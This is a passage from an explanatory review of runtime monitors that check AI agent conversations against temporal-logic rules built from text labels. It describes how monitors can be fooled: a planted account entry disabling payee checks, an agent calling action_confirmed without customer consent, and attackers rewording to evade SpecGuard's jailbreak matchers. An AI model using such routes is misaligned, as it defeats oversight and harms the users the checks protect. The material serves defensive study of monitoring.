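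The attacker partly controls the history that makes these rules precise. Kekatos and colleagues inserted one line into the material the agent had read, formatted like an account entry and naming the attacker as a known party. The payee rule then missed 94 per cent of the 403 attacks it had previously caught, and the email rule missed 99 per cent of 203. The labelling code worked as written, but it looked for an account number in a certain format, which the attacker could supply.

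Their repair treats a payee as known only if the name was returned by a lookup that the agent itself made. The planted line then never worked, and the rules caught the same attacks and fired on the same number of harmless runs as before. A developer who tested only on unpoisoned traces therefore couldn't tell the weak version from the strong one. Kekatos and colleagues claim protection only against the attack they tried. An attacker who can corrupt the lookup tool would still get through. An attacker who pays a penny into the victim's account might too, since a genuine lookup would then return the attacker as a past sender.

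### Where interpretation comes back

"The agent called delete_file" is an exact proposition, but "the agent did something destructive" depends on someone deciding which tools are destructive. Kekatos and colleagues classified tools by searching their names for certain words. Their list of approval words included "ack", for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "slack". Every call to a tool that invited a user to Slack, a workplace messaging service, counted as an approval and prevented the rules from triggering for the rest of the run. They found and corrected this error, but the corrected labeller fully matched a hand-made classification for only 47 of 54 tools.

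Four monitors agreed on all 347 violations in the STAC data. Two of them were independent of both the researchers' own code and MonPoly's standard engine. All four used the same labels, so their agreement could not have revealed a labelling error.

A developer with a fixed set of tools can avoid the word search by classifying each tool by hand. This works less well for a tool whose effect depends on its input. A tool that runs shell commands has the same name whether the command lists files or erases them, so the monitor would have to analyse the command.

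Free-text arguments are harder still to check. Code can verify that an email went to an address in the directory, but not that the body contains no confidential information. Kekatos and colleagues also tried their rules on R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The rules fired on 23.6 per cent of the unsafe records and 16.3 per cent of the safe ones, so they barely distinguished between the two. Most of the unsafe records involve harms that depend on what the text means, such as misinformation or a privacy leak.

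Approval often isn't a recorded event, even when the trace appears to contain it. The retail policy requires the agent to describe each change and obtain an explicit "yes" from the customer. In the Agent-C tests, the agent itself records this approval by calling a tool named action_confirmed. The rule for cancelling an order checks only that the agent made that call with the right order number, not that the customer agreed. An agent whose cancellation has just failed could therefore satisfy the rule by calling action_confirmed without asking the customer. Ferrando points out that a model's statement that someone approved an action is not evidence of approval. A button that the customer presses would provide such evidence, if the agent cannot press it.

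The firm with the investment assistant could use the same approach. Suppose savers enter their risk tolerance in a form, and the assistant can buy a fund only by calling a purchase tool. The rule "no purchase until the form is complete" then needs no interpretation, and a checkpoint can enforce it. This is a different rule, though, because the assistant could still name an index fund in the chat at turn 4, and the saver could buy it elsewhere.

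### Hard and advisory checks in a car

Some systems separate the part of a policy that needs judgement from the rest. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) does this for a voice assistant that operates a car's windows, climate control and navigation. Its harness, AgentGuardUtil, reviews each draft reply and its tool calls before the driver hears the reply or the car acts.

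A language model first translates the manufacturer's written policy into rules, some of which code can execute. One clause requires the assistant, when it switches on the air conditioning, to close any window more than 20 per cent open. If the four windows are 25, 100, 0 and 10 per cent open and the assistant's draft set of calls only switches on the air conditioning, the code finds that the calls to close the first two windows are missing and sends them back to the assistant, ready to copy. The code also simulates the draft's actions, so it would catch a draft that both opened the windows and switched on the air conditioning.

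Findings from such checks are either hard or advisory. A hard finding, such as a location code in the draft that no earlier tool result contained, always stands. An advisory finding goes to a second language model, the critic, which can confirm or discard it but cannot add new findings. Bouchekir and colleagues say that a bad answer from the critic can therefore only lose an advisory finding and never cause a spurious correction. That seems too strong, because the critic could wrongly confirm a mistaken advisory finding.

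A hard finding can still be wrong, because the rules come from a language model's translation. One hard check also has to read free text, because it searches the conversation for a question that the driver answered with "yes". Hard findings don't always block the draft either. The assistant has a limited number of rounds to revise, then one final attempt if hard findings remain, and the published algorithm releases that version without checking it again. If a check crashes, the harness ignores it. Agent-C's theorem would not hold for a system built this way.

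The harness took part in CAR-bench, a competition for in-car assistants, with Claude Opus 4.8 writing the drafts. It had three attempts at each of 30 hidden tasks. It succeeded on all three attempts in 53.3 per cent of tasks, against 50 per cent for the organisers' baseline, a difference of one task. It succeeded at least once in 80 per cent, against 66.7 per cent for the baseline. It used more than four times as many tokens as the baseline and took about 19 seconds per turn instead of three.

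The differences between categories are more informative, although each category contains only ten tasks. A single attempt succeeded 90 per cent of the time on tasks that test whether the assistant invents things, where code can look up the answer, but only half the time on ambiguous requests. Bouchekir and colleagues explain that code can check that the assistant asked a question and received a "yes", but nothing in the transcript or the tool definitions shows whether it should have asked, so the harness leaves that judgement to the critic.

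## Propositions that have to be judged from text

Code also cannot look up whether a message recommends an investment. Both propositions in the investment rule are about what a message means, so a person, a model or a set of text rules has to label the message. The label can fail in three ways: the labeller can get a clear case wrong, competent people can disagree about the case, or the answer can depend on something the labeller doesn't see. The table gives examples for s and for "the user has consented", a proposition that many agent policies need.

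| | The user states a tolerance for risk | The user has consented |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | "I could bear a 10 per cent fall", labelled "no" | "No, leave my order alone", labelled "yes" |
| Borderline case | "I'm not much of a gambler" | "I suppose so" |
| Missing context | "The middle one, please", when the labeller doesn't see the list of risk levels | "Yes, if there's no fee", when the labeller doesn't see the bill |

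### Why only mistakes have an ordinary error rate

An error rate is normally the share of labels that differ from the right answer. A developer measures it by finding the right answer for each message in a sample and counting the mismatches. This works for a message such as "I could bear a 10 per cent fall", because any competent reader would label it the same way. A better labeller would make fewer mistakes on such messages.

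There may be no correct label for the remark "I'm not much of a gambler." If half of a firm's compliance officers count it as a statement of risk tolerance and half don't, half of them will disagree with whichever label the labeller assigns. The developer can measure how often the labeller's labels match a particular officer's, but the result depends on which officer is chosen, and a more capable model won't change that.

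The question about the fee does have a right answer, but a labeller that reads only these words can't be right in both cases, because the words are the same whether or not the bill includes a fee. Ferrando's condition for logs applies here too. An auditor who has the bills could count the mismatches, but the count would mostly reflect how often the firm charges a fee. Showing the labeller the bill would fix the problem.

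Sometimes the missing context is elsewhere in the conversation, which is why Alamdari and colleagues let the labeller read the whole history. Later turns can also undermine earlier ones. He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, built a program that records which earlier claims each claim depends on. If someone withdraws a claim, the program traces everything that depended on it. For the user who agreed on condition that there was no fee, it could flag the consent as soon as a fee came up.

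He and colleagues prove that this search finds exactly the recorded dependents. But a language model records them, and if it never links the consent to the fee, the search will miss the connection. In their experiments, they separate the search from the recording by running one version on structured updates supplied with the test data and another on raw text.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness makes a related distinction between absolute and relative borderline cases. Absolute cases are impossible to settle, such as whether cutting off one head of a two-headed man decapitates him. Relative cases, which are more common, can't be settled by one method of inquiry but might be by another. The fee is a relative case because the bill settles it, even though the message doesn't. The gambler remark is closer to an absolute case. The assistant could ask the user what loss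 they would accept and get an exact figure, but that wouldn't settle whether the earlier remark had already stated a tolerance.

Vague words can still follow a regular pattern of use. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* entry models "tall" with a threshold that varies from one judgement to the next, following a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. Under this model, people would call a 180 cm man tall half the time and a 185 cm man tall about 84 per cent of the time. These percentages describe how people use the word, so measuring the man more accurately would not change them.

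### Disagreement in safety labelling

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. They fitted a small, readable model to each person's ratings to infer the rules that person seemed to follow. Some raters had marked conversations unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the task was to rate only the assistant's reply. Clearer instructions should reduce this mistake.

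Other raters objected when the assistant changed the subject instead of correcting a user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. Safety experts had labelled these replies safe, but Oesterling and colleagues think the objections have merit, since the policy didn't say how to treat such replies. They also found that groups of raters differed. In one conversation, the user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the assistant replied kindly and asked about Mount Everest. Millennials as a group rated this reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Clarifying the policy wouldn't necessarily end that dispute, because the raters may want different policies.

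Experts can disagree too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate, and attributes this to their different clinical frameworks.

The amount of disagreement a study finds depends heavily on the cases it includes. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, ten annotators judged each sampled item with the relevant written rule in front of them. Their individual answers matched the benchmark's labels 88.1 per cent of the time on simple queries, but only 72.6 per cent on responses written to fall near a policy boundary. Some of those mismatches may be errors in the benchmark, since a language model produced its labels. A labeller's measured accuracy would presumably also fall as the share of borderline messages in the sample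 rose.

The annotation form can also affect the result. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) separate three sources of variation in ratings: real differences of interpretation, lapses of attention, and having to pick one answer when several seem reasonable. They write the observed split of answers as F(Eθ), where θ is the distribution of considered views, E adds the lapses and F adds the forced choice.

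Suppose 100 compliance officers consider the gambler remark carefully and make no slips. Twenty think only "yes" is reasonable, 30 think only "no" is, and 50 would accept either, but the form requires a choice. If 40 of those 50 tick "yes", "yes" wins 60 to 40, but if only ten do, "no" wins 70 to 30. An instruction to tick "yes" if in doubt could therefore reverse the majority without changing anyone's view of the remark.

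This affects which labeller a developer chooses. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial language models as judges of toxic comments. The model selected by the usual validation method performed 34 per cent worse than the one selected by their own method. The researchers recommend letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. An ordinary two-valued monitor, however, cannot take "either" as an input.

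### What can count as the correct label

A written definition can settle borderline cases. The investment firm could decide that s holds only if the user gives a maximum loss or chooses a named risk level. The gambler remark then doesn't count, and accepting it is a labelling error. But the firm chose this definition, and it may exclude statements that the policy's author would have accepted.

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, tested detailed definitions for content moderation at Cisco, which sells AI security products. Their definition of harassment is more than 300 lines long and includes required elements and worked examples. Compared with one-paragraph definitions, the detailed definitions reduced disagreement between language models by a factor of up to 57 on real chat conversations.

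People found the long definitions harder to apply. When three human annotators used the full definition to label users' intent to commit non-violent crimes in 392 test conversations, they were not unanimous about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for three language models. The human annotators disagreed much less often about harassment (4 per cent) and hate speech (2 per cent). The models' agreement is useful evidence that a definition leaves little room for interpretation, although they may also agree because they interpret text in similar ways. Their agreement doesn't show that the definition covers the right cases.

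A firm can also take the majority view of a group of annotators. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of risk awareness in agents, used three annotators per item. Of the 243 items it kept, 165 had unanimous labels, 67 had a majority and 11 were tied. The majority label is easy to compute, but it depends on who is in the group. Oesterling and colleagues also object that a majority vote treats slips, unclear policies and differences of value alike, and can erase a minority's view of what is harmful.

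The remaining option is to let a named authority decide, such as the firm's head of compliance. *AURA-Eval* had reviewers decide unresolved items and kept their final labels separate from the annotators' answers to preserve a record of the original disagreement. The psychiatrists' results suggest that specifying "an expert" is too vague. Someone has to name the person or committee and record its rulings, because otherwise two auditors may consult different experts and get different answers.

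With any of these standards, the developer can measure an error rate for borderline cases too. The developer has to name the standard when reporting the rate, as in "2 per cent of labels differ from version 3 of the written definition". None of these standards supplies missing context. For example, a head of compliance who hasn't seen the bill can't tell whether the user's condition was met.

### How much a proposition should contain

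Vague propositions cause more trouble the more they cover. The firm might define a proposition v, "the assistant recommended an investment too early", and monitor the rule "always not v". This leaves almost nothing for the logic to do, because the labeller has to spot the recommendation, search the earlier turns for a statement of risk tolerance and compare the order, which is the monitor's job. "Harmful answer" has the same defect, because a labeller who applies it has already decided the verdict that the monitor should reach.

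Like any text pattern, very narrow propositions are unreliable because wording varies. If r held whenever a message contained the word "buy" and the name of a fund, the labeller would miss "I'd put the lot in the bond fund" but flag "you can't buy the index fund through us".

"The user has consented" can be split at a level between these two. Let d hold when the assistant describes the proposed change, y when the user answers "yes", w when the user withdraws the answer, and c when the assistant makes the change. With one message per step, the rule becomes

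always (c implies (not w since (y and previous d)))

The formula now handles the sequence of events, including withdrawal, and the labeller answers narrower questions. These can still be hard, such as whether the description was clear enough or whether "I suppose so" counts as "yes". The formula also lets one "yes" cover any number of later changes, so a real policy would have to tie each answer to a particular order.

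Splitting a judgement into facts can also change it. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras et al., 2023) found that annotators label things differently when asked a factual question than when asked whether something breaks a rule based on those facts. A model trained on the factual labels therefore made measurable errors when used to judge violations. A monitor that combines factual propositions in a formula may have a similar problem. Even if every proposition is right, people who judge the conversation as a whole might disagree with the verdict.

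### How SpecGuard turns a conversation into labels

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, looked for a workable level of detail for detecting multi-turn jailbreaks, in which a user leads a model past its safety rules over several messages. They admitted a proposition only if it passed four tests. The program must be able to decide it from the conversation so far, it must describe an observation and not a verdict, it must help separate similar conversations that differ in safety, and more than one rule must be able to use it. Fifteen propositions passed:

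| Subject | Propositions |
|---|---|
| History | harmful context; earlier source of the objective |
| User's message | harmful objective; request for execution; evasion tactic; request to continue; increase in intent; reference to an earlier objective |
| Assistant's reply | substantive content; procedural detail; specific method; enabling an action; targeted content; partial assistance; effective refusal |

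52 text matchers produce the labels, using word lists, patterns and structural cues such as numbered steps or code blocks, in English and Chinese. Each match records the exact words that triggered it. Six further matchers link pieces of evidence, such as "carry on" and an objective from an earlier turn. A final set of conditions decides which propositions hold. Detailed assistance requires evidence of a harmful subject and a procedure within a window of at most three neighbouring units of text, plus a parameter or code, and no effective refusal. These conditions are meant to exclude isolated keywords and safety discussions.

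A step in SpecGuard is one user message and its reply. Ten formulas describe forbidden patterns, so here the monitor raises an alarm when a formula is *satisfied*. In the table, "help" means the reply has substantive content and no effective refusal. "Detailed help" means the reply also contains at least one of procedural detail, a specific method, an enabled action or targeted content.

| Rule | In one exchange | In the next exchange |
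|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful objective, request for execution, and help with procedural detail | |
| 2 | harmful context, and help with a specific method | |
| 3 | harmful objective, request for execution, and help that enables an action or has targeted content | |
| 4 | harmful objective, evasion tactic, and detailed help | |
| 5 | harmful objective | request to continue, and detailed help |
| 6 | harmful objective | increase in intent, and detailed help |
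| 7 | effective refusal | request to continue or reference to an earlier objective, and detailed help |
| 8 | partial assistance | request to continue or increase in intent, and detailed help |
| 9 | earlier source of the objective | request to continue or reference to an earlier objective, and detailed help |
| 10 | harmful context, and detailed help | the same again |

Suppose a user asks how to get into a colleague's email account and the assistant refuses. The user then writes "carry on anyway", and the assistant gives instructions. If the labels are correct, this conversation satisfies rules 5 and 7. Each rule becomes an automaton with two or three states that tracks at most the previous exchange. SpecGuard can hold back a reply until the automata have checked it, or it can check a finished conversation.

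No formula in SpecGuard relates events more than one exchange apart. For older events, SpecGuard relies on the two history propositions, which the labelling code computes. If the investment rule were built this way, the labeller would track "once s" and the formula would check only the current exchange.

Li and colleagues also ban 11 predicates that restate the verdict, such as "response unsafe" and "harmful delivery". They injected these into test traces and confirmed that SpecGuard ignored them. But the ban only covers listed names, and some of the intermediate facts that SpecGuard accepts are close to verdicts. The fact "argumentative harm delivered" makes both "substantive content" and "targeted content" true, and "requests harmful advocacy" makes both "harmful objective" and "request for execution" true. Together, these two facts satisfy rule 3 unless the reply also counts as a refusal,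 so in this case the labelling code largely determines the verdict before the logic is applied.

### SpecGuard's results

Li and colleagues tested SpecGuard on 10,075 conversations from three benchmarks, with the same propositions and rules throughout. They compared it with four guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe text. Recall is the share of positive conversations that caused an alarm, and F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that were correct.

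| Benchmark | Recall, % | False-alarm rate, % | F1 | Best F1 of a guard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4 | 2.8 | 0.981 | 0.759 |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9 | 10.7 | 0.942 | 0.652 |
| SafeMTData, English | 90.7 | 3.6 | 0.939 | 0.717 |

These results are strong for a program that has no trained parameters and took about 14 milliseconds per turn on an ordinary processor. SpecGuard's weak point is its false-alarm rate on the English version of SafeDialBench, where it flagged about 11 per cent (roughly 175) of the 1,634 conversations that contained no violation. WildGuard, the best guard model there, had a false-alarm rate of 0.9 per cent but caught fewer than half of the violations. The comparison also somewhat favours SpecGuard, because the guard models judged each exchange without access to earlier ones.

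Most of the detection performance came from the four rules that cover a single exchange. On the Chinese benchmark, these rules reached an F1 of 0.975, and adding the six rules that span two exchanges raised it to 0.981. The gain was larger on English SafeDialBench (0.899 to 0.942) and on SafeMTData (0.877 to 0.939), where the added rules caught 184 more attacks and raised five more false alarms. The labels were the same in each comparison, so the gains come from the added rules.

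The benchmarks define a positive case differently. SafeDialBench counts a conversation as positive only if the assistant broke a safety rule, while SafeMTData counts any complete attack attempt, even if the assistant's final reply is a refusal. If a user attacks and the assistant refuses throughout, a monitor that raises no alarm is correct under SafeDialBench but misses a violation under SafeMTData. Berlin and Swanda avoid this confusion by giving each conversation separate labels for the user's intent and for harmful content.

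These figures are for whole conversations. Li and colleagues don't report accuracy for any of the 15 propositions, and it can't be worked out from the totals because an alarm can be correct even when a label is wrong. The mistaken label may itself trigger the alarm, or one rule may trigger it after a labelling error has disabled another.

### Repeatable labels can still be wrong

SpecGuard's labels are deterministic. Each alarm comes with a record of the rule, the exchanges, the propositions and the words that triggered them, and a checking program can replay this record. In one test, Li and colleagues generated 5,000 random sequences of propositions. These caused 995 alarms with 1,652 records, and every record replayed correctly. But the sequences did not come from real conversations, so the test could not have revealed a misread message.

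Suppose the investment firm writes a matcher for s that looks for "risk" near "low", "medium" or "high". A user writes, "My sister says the risk is low." The matcher labels the message s, although the user has reported someone else's opinion of an investment, not their own risk tolerance. An auditor who replays the check will get the same label. The record proves that the words occur in the message, but the auditor has to read the message to see that the label is wrong.

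As with TRAC and *LEANGUARD*, the correctness proof for SpecGuard covers only the steps after the program extracts the propositions from the text, as Li and colleagues state. To check the extraction, someone would have to label a sample of conversations for all 15 propositions, using a stated definition, and compare those labels with SpecGuard's.

Determinism makes errors easier to find and repair. An auditor can see which pattern misfired, change it and rerun every stored conversation to see what else changes. Determinism also helps an attacker, because a message that gets past the matchers once will get past them every time in the same context. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who adapts to the model's replies, but their benchmarks contain fixed conversations. The results therefore don't show how SpecGuard would perform against someone who had read its rules and reworded messages to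 avoid them.

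## How wrong labels change the monitor's verdict

A monitor combines the labels from many turns into one verdict. How often that verdict is wrong therefore depends on the rule, the length of the conversation and whether errors tend to occur together, as well as on the labeller's error rate per message.

The calculations below use two error rates for each proposition. The false-positive rate is how often the labeller assigns the proposition to turns where it doesn't hold, and the miss rate is how often the labeller fails to assign it to turns where it does. Both rates depend on a fixed standard for the correct label, such as the firm's written definition.

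### False alarms in a long conversation

A simple example is the rule "never p", where p might be "the assistant reveals another customer's address". Suppose the assistant never does this, but at each of the conversation's n turns the labeller wrongly assigns p with probability a, independently of the other turns. The monitor raises no alarm only if all n labels are right, which has probability (1 − a)ⁿ, so the probability of a false alarm is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

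| False-positive rate per turn | 10 turns | 50 turns | 200 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

An error rate of one per cent is not pessimistic. The language models that Alamdari and colleagues tested as labellers were right 77 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the environment, though that accuracy covers both kinds of error.

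Missed violations don't accumulate in this way. If the assistant reveals an address at one turn out of 50 and the miss rate is 5 per cent, the monitor raises no alarm in only about 3 per cent of such conversations (0.05 × 0.99⁴⁹). The figure is below 5 per cent because a false p at another turn sometimes raises the alarm. The verdict is then right by accident, but the wrong turn is flagged. If the assistant reveals an address three times, the labeller misses all three in only one in 8,000 conversations, again assuming independent errors.

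### One false "s" switches the investment rule off

Because "once s" stays true after the first s, a single false s at turn 3 makes the monitor approve every later recommendation.

Suppose the user never states a risk tolerance and the assistant first recommends an investment at turn 20. The labeller has a 1 per cent false-positive rate for s (the user states a risk tolerance) and a 5 per cent miss rate for r (the assistant recommends an investment). The monitor catches the violation only if the labeller assigns r at turn 20 and has not assigned s at any of the first 20 turns. If errors are independent, the chance of this is 0.95 × 0.99²⁰, or about 0.78, so the monitor misses the violation about 22 per cent of the time. Most of these misses come from false positives for s, even though the error rate per turn for s is a fifth of the rate for r. If the first recommendation came at turn 100,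 the monitor would miss the violation about 65 per cent of the time.

If the assistant repeats the advice at turns 22 and 24, the chance that the monitor raises no alarm falls only from 22 to 18 per cent. The labeller will almost certainly recognise at least one of the three messages, but a false s before turn 20 stops the monitor from raising an alarm for any of them.

An easy improvement is to have the code ignore s on the assistant's messages, since only the user can state the user's tolerance. If user and assistant alternate, only ten messages before the recommendation at turn 20 can then carry a false s, and the monitor misses 14 per cent of violations instead of 22.

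Mascle and colleagues describe a similar weakness in rules of the form "if *a* always holds, then *b* always holds". A single step at which *a* fails makes the whole rule true, whatever happens to *b*. If a labeller missed *a* at just one step where it held, the rule would no longer require anything of *b*.

### Which errors hide violations

The investment rule is "r implies once s". Wrongly labelling r as true can cause a false alarm, while wrongly labelling s as true can hide a violation. The effects differ because the rule is equivalent to "not r, or once s", where r is negated and s is not.

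This works for any formula in the logic. Making one part of an "and", an "or" or any temporal operator true at more steps can never turn the result from true to false. "Not" reverses the direction. A developer can therefore find out what an error can do just by counting the negations above a proposition, with the left side of "implies" counting as one.

| Negations above the proposition | Example | A false positive can | A miss can |
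|---|---|---|---|
| Even number, including none | s | hide a violation | cause a false alarm |
| Odd number | r | cause a false alarm | hide a violation |

In the version of the rule that lets the user withdraw the statement, "always (r implies (not w since s))", w belongs in the same row as r because a missed withdrawal can hide a violation.

For some propositions, a false label can either create an alarm or hide one. SpecGuard's seventh rule raises an alarm when one exchange contains an effective refusal and the next contains detailed help. An exchange counts as "detailed help" only if it contains no effective refusal. Wrongly labelling an exchange as an "effective refusal" can therefore create an alarm if it is the earlier exchange and hide one if it is the later exchange.

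The same reasoning gives a guarantee for labellers that err in only one direction on each label. If the labeller never assigns r wrongly and never misses an s, every violation the monitor reports is real, even if the labeller misses many recommendations and often assigns s wrongly. Correcting its labels could only add r's or remove s's, and neither change can make a false formula true. Conversely, if the labeller never misses an r and never assigns s wrongly, the monitor reports every real violation.

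No labeller of free text makes errors in only one direction, but a developer can bias it towards either missed violations or false alarms. For a monitor that blocks messages, the developer could label only clear recommendations as r and accept "I'm not much of a gambler" as s. For an audit that must not overlook anything, the firm would label even possible recommendations as r, accept only clear statements as s, and have people check the extra alarms.

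### Errors that occur together

The figures above assume that labelling errors are independent, which is doubtful because these errors often share a cause. If a user's phrasing misleads the labeller at turn 5, it may well do so again at turn 9.

Even without assuming that labelling errors are independent, we can limit the chance of a false alarm for "never p" over n turns. It is at least a, the chance that the label at any one turn is wrong. It is at most n × a, or 1 if that is smaller, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. For a 1 per cent error rate and 50 turns, the chance of a false alarm is therefore between 1 and 50 per cent. It is 1 per cent if the labeller misreads every turn of one conversation in a hundred and no turns of the others, and 50 per cent if half the conversations contain exactly one error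 each.

In a less extreme case, suppose a tenth of all conversations concern pensions, and the labeller wrongly assigns p at 10 per cent of the turns in those conversations and never elsewhere. The average error rate is still 1 per cent. Over 50 turns, the monitor then raises a false alarm in 9.9 per cent of all conversations instead of 39.5 per cent. But these false alarms occur in nearly every conversation about pensions, which makes the monitor useless for those customers.

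Violations are more likely to be missed when the labeller's errors are correlated. If it misses 5 per cent of address disclosures and its errors are independent, it will overlook all three disclosures in one conversation in 8,000. If it tends to miss all three or none, that figure can be as high as 5 per cent. An attacker who reuses a wording that the labeller misses can succeed even more often, because the 5 per cent is an average over ordinary messages.

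For the investment rule with a first recommendation at turn 20, the chance of missing the violation is between 5 and 25 per cent, however the labelling errors are correlated. The lower limit is the miss rate for r, and the upper limit adds 1 per cent for each of 20 possible false labels. If the errors are independent, the chance is 22 per cent, which is close to the top of this range.

The upper limit is useful because it holds however the errors are correlated. If a developer wants false alarms in at most 1 per cent of 50-turn conversations, a false-positive rate of 0.02 per cent per turn is enough. That rate has to hold for the kind of conversation being monitored, as the pensions example shows.

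### When violations are rare

Even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate for whole conversations can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it detects 90 per cent of the conversations that contain a violation and raises an alarm in 5 per cent of those that don't. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a violation, 100,000 conversations give these totals:

| | Conversations | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With a violation | 100 | 90 |
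| Without a violation | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,085 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms (about 1.8 per cent) are true, so a reviewer has to read about 56 flagged conversations to find one real violation. If half the conversations in a test set contained violations, about 95 per cent of the same monitor's alarms would be true. On the English version of SafeDialBench, SpecGuard has 96.9 per cent recall and a false-alarm rate of 10.7 per cent. If those rates held where violations were as rare as in the first case, 0.9 per cent of its alarms would be true.

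Even if the monitor caught all 100 violations, the share of true alarms would rise only to 2 per cent. For half the alarms to be true, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.09 per cent. For "never p" over 50 turns, that means roughly one false label in 55,000.

The absence of an alarm is more informative here. The monitor doesn't flag 94,915 conversations, and ten of them contain a violation. That is about one in 9,500, compared with one in 1,000 before monitoring.

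Base rates also affect what an auditor can report about the system as a whole. The monitor flags 5.1 per cent of conversations, about 50 times the true share of violations. An auditor who knows the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates can correct for this by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the share flagged and dividing by the difference between the two rates. Here, that gives (5.085 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 0.1 per cent, which is the true share. But a small error in the false-alarm rate can greatly change the estimate. If the auditor believed the rate was 4.9 per cent, the estimate would more than double.

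### Monitoring lossy and corrupted traces

Runtime verification research also covers unreliable input, though the errors it studies usually arise in recording or transmission. Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021), in *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, give the example of the Mars Science Laboratory rover, whose data reach Earth out of order, with some low-priority messages days late. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) warns that a monitor that treats an incomplete record as complete can miss violations or report false ones. It proposes building monitors for an explicit model of the loss.

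Some of this work assumes that the monitor knows where the gaps are. Bartocci (2013), in *Monitoring with uncertainty*, marks unmonitored stretches of the trace with a dash. Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information*, let a gap stand for every sequence of events that could have occurred there, so the monitor's output stays sound. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) describes work on past-time LTL in which some properties remain monitorable after events are lost, if the monitor then observes suitable events. In the investment example, if turn 3 were missing from the log, nobody could tell whether the recommendation at turn 4 was too early, but the clear statement at turn 5 would still be enough to judge turn 6.

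A wrong label leaves no gap, because it looks exactly like a right one. Kauffman and colleagues' model is closer to this situation, since their monitor knows what kind of damage can occur but not where it has occurred. They define four kinds of damage to a trace, which they call mutations, and call a rule immune to a mutation if the verdict is always the same with and without it. The investment rule is immune to one of them:

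| Mutation | What happens to the trace | Effect on the investment rule |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | a step disappears | losing s can cause a false alarm; losing r can hide a violation |
| Corruption | one step's labels change to any others | either error |
| Stutter | a step appears twice in a row | none |
| Reordering | two neighbouring steps change places | either error, if the steps are r and s |

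Kauffman and colleagues prove that a rule immune to one mutation of a given kind is immune to any number of them. A wrong label is a mutation, and enough wrong labels can turn any trace into any other of the same length. A rule immune to wrong labels would therefore have the same verdict at turn 50 for every possible conversation. So no rule worth monitoring is immune to a labeller that can make any error at any turn, even if the labeller makes only one error in the whole conversation.

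A guarantee then requires a narrower description of the noise. Kauffman and colleagues suggest that engineers define their own mutations from knowledge of the system. For example, a protocol may drop low-priority messages but always deliver urgent ones. They also show that some verdicts can stay reliable even when noise makes others unreliable. If a channel only loses events, a "satisfied" verdict for "eventually a" is still reliable, because the channel cannot add an a. The guarantee for one-sided labellers works the same way.

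The effect of a missed event also depends on the rule's structure. *Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (2026) relates a rule's sensitivity to missed events to whether those events are interchangeable or irreplaceable. If a user states a tolerance at three turns, the labeller can miss two of the statements without causing a false alarm at a later recommendation, because the investment rule needs only one. If only one recommendation comes before the user states a tolerance, it is irreplaceable, and the monitor will miss the violation if the labeller misses that recommendation.

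Worst-case results like these hold even if an attacker chooses the errors, as long as the errors are of the assumed kind. An engineer can defend that assumption for a radio link by pointing to the protocol. A developer who uses a language model to read free text has no comparable defence and usually has to rely on measured error rates.

### Resetting after a verdict

TRAC has a resetting variant that restores the original formula after every definite verdict. Alamdari and colleagues offer it to users who want to monitor "reasonable compliance" or count violations. It works well for "never p" because every p label produces its own alarm, and an auditor can compare the number of alarms with the number expected from false positives alone. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, a compliant conversation of 200 turns produces two false alarms on average, so ten alarms in one conversation would deserve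 attention.

Resetting the program after each verdict can stop it from checking rules about order correctly. With "not r until s", any turn labelled r or s produces a verdict and a reset, so the program keeps no record of an earlier s and flags every turn that has r without s. In the six-turn example, it would report violations at turns 4 and 6 on both the generous and the strict labels, even though turn 6 complies with the rule on either reading. The reset does prevent a false s from affecting later turns, but only because it discards every s, including the correct ones.

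The algorithm also empties the witness at each reset, so the record of a later violation contains nothing from before the reset. Alamdari and colleagues produced the correct answers for their audit experiments by running the same resetting program on perfect labels, so their scores can't show whether resetting itself distorted any of the rules.

With the past-time form of the investment rule, the monitor can continue after a violation without a reset. A false s can still make the monitor miss a violation, but the developer can limit this by letting statements expire. If s counts only for the current turn and the nine before it, the chance of missing a given violation stays at about 14 per cent however late in the conversation it occurs. However, genuine statements also expire, so the assistant has to ask the same user again.

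The graded verdicts of Mascle and colleagues also keep one bad step from deciding the outcome. In their example, a drone has to remain stable throughout its mission but has a shaky take-off. An ordinary monitor reports a final violation, while theirs reports a partial violation and then, once the drone steadies, a partial satisfaction. After that, the verdict for "always stable" never changes. One unstable reading out of 200 produces the same result as 100 out of 200, so separating labelling noise from persistent misbehaviour still requires counting the unstable readings.

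### Requiring repeated evidence

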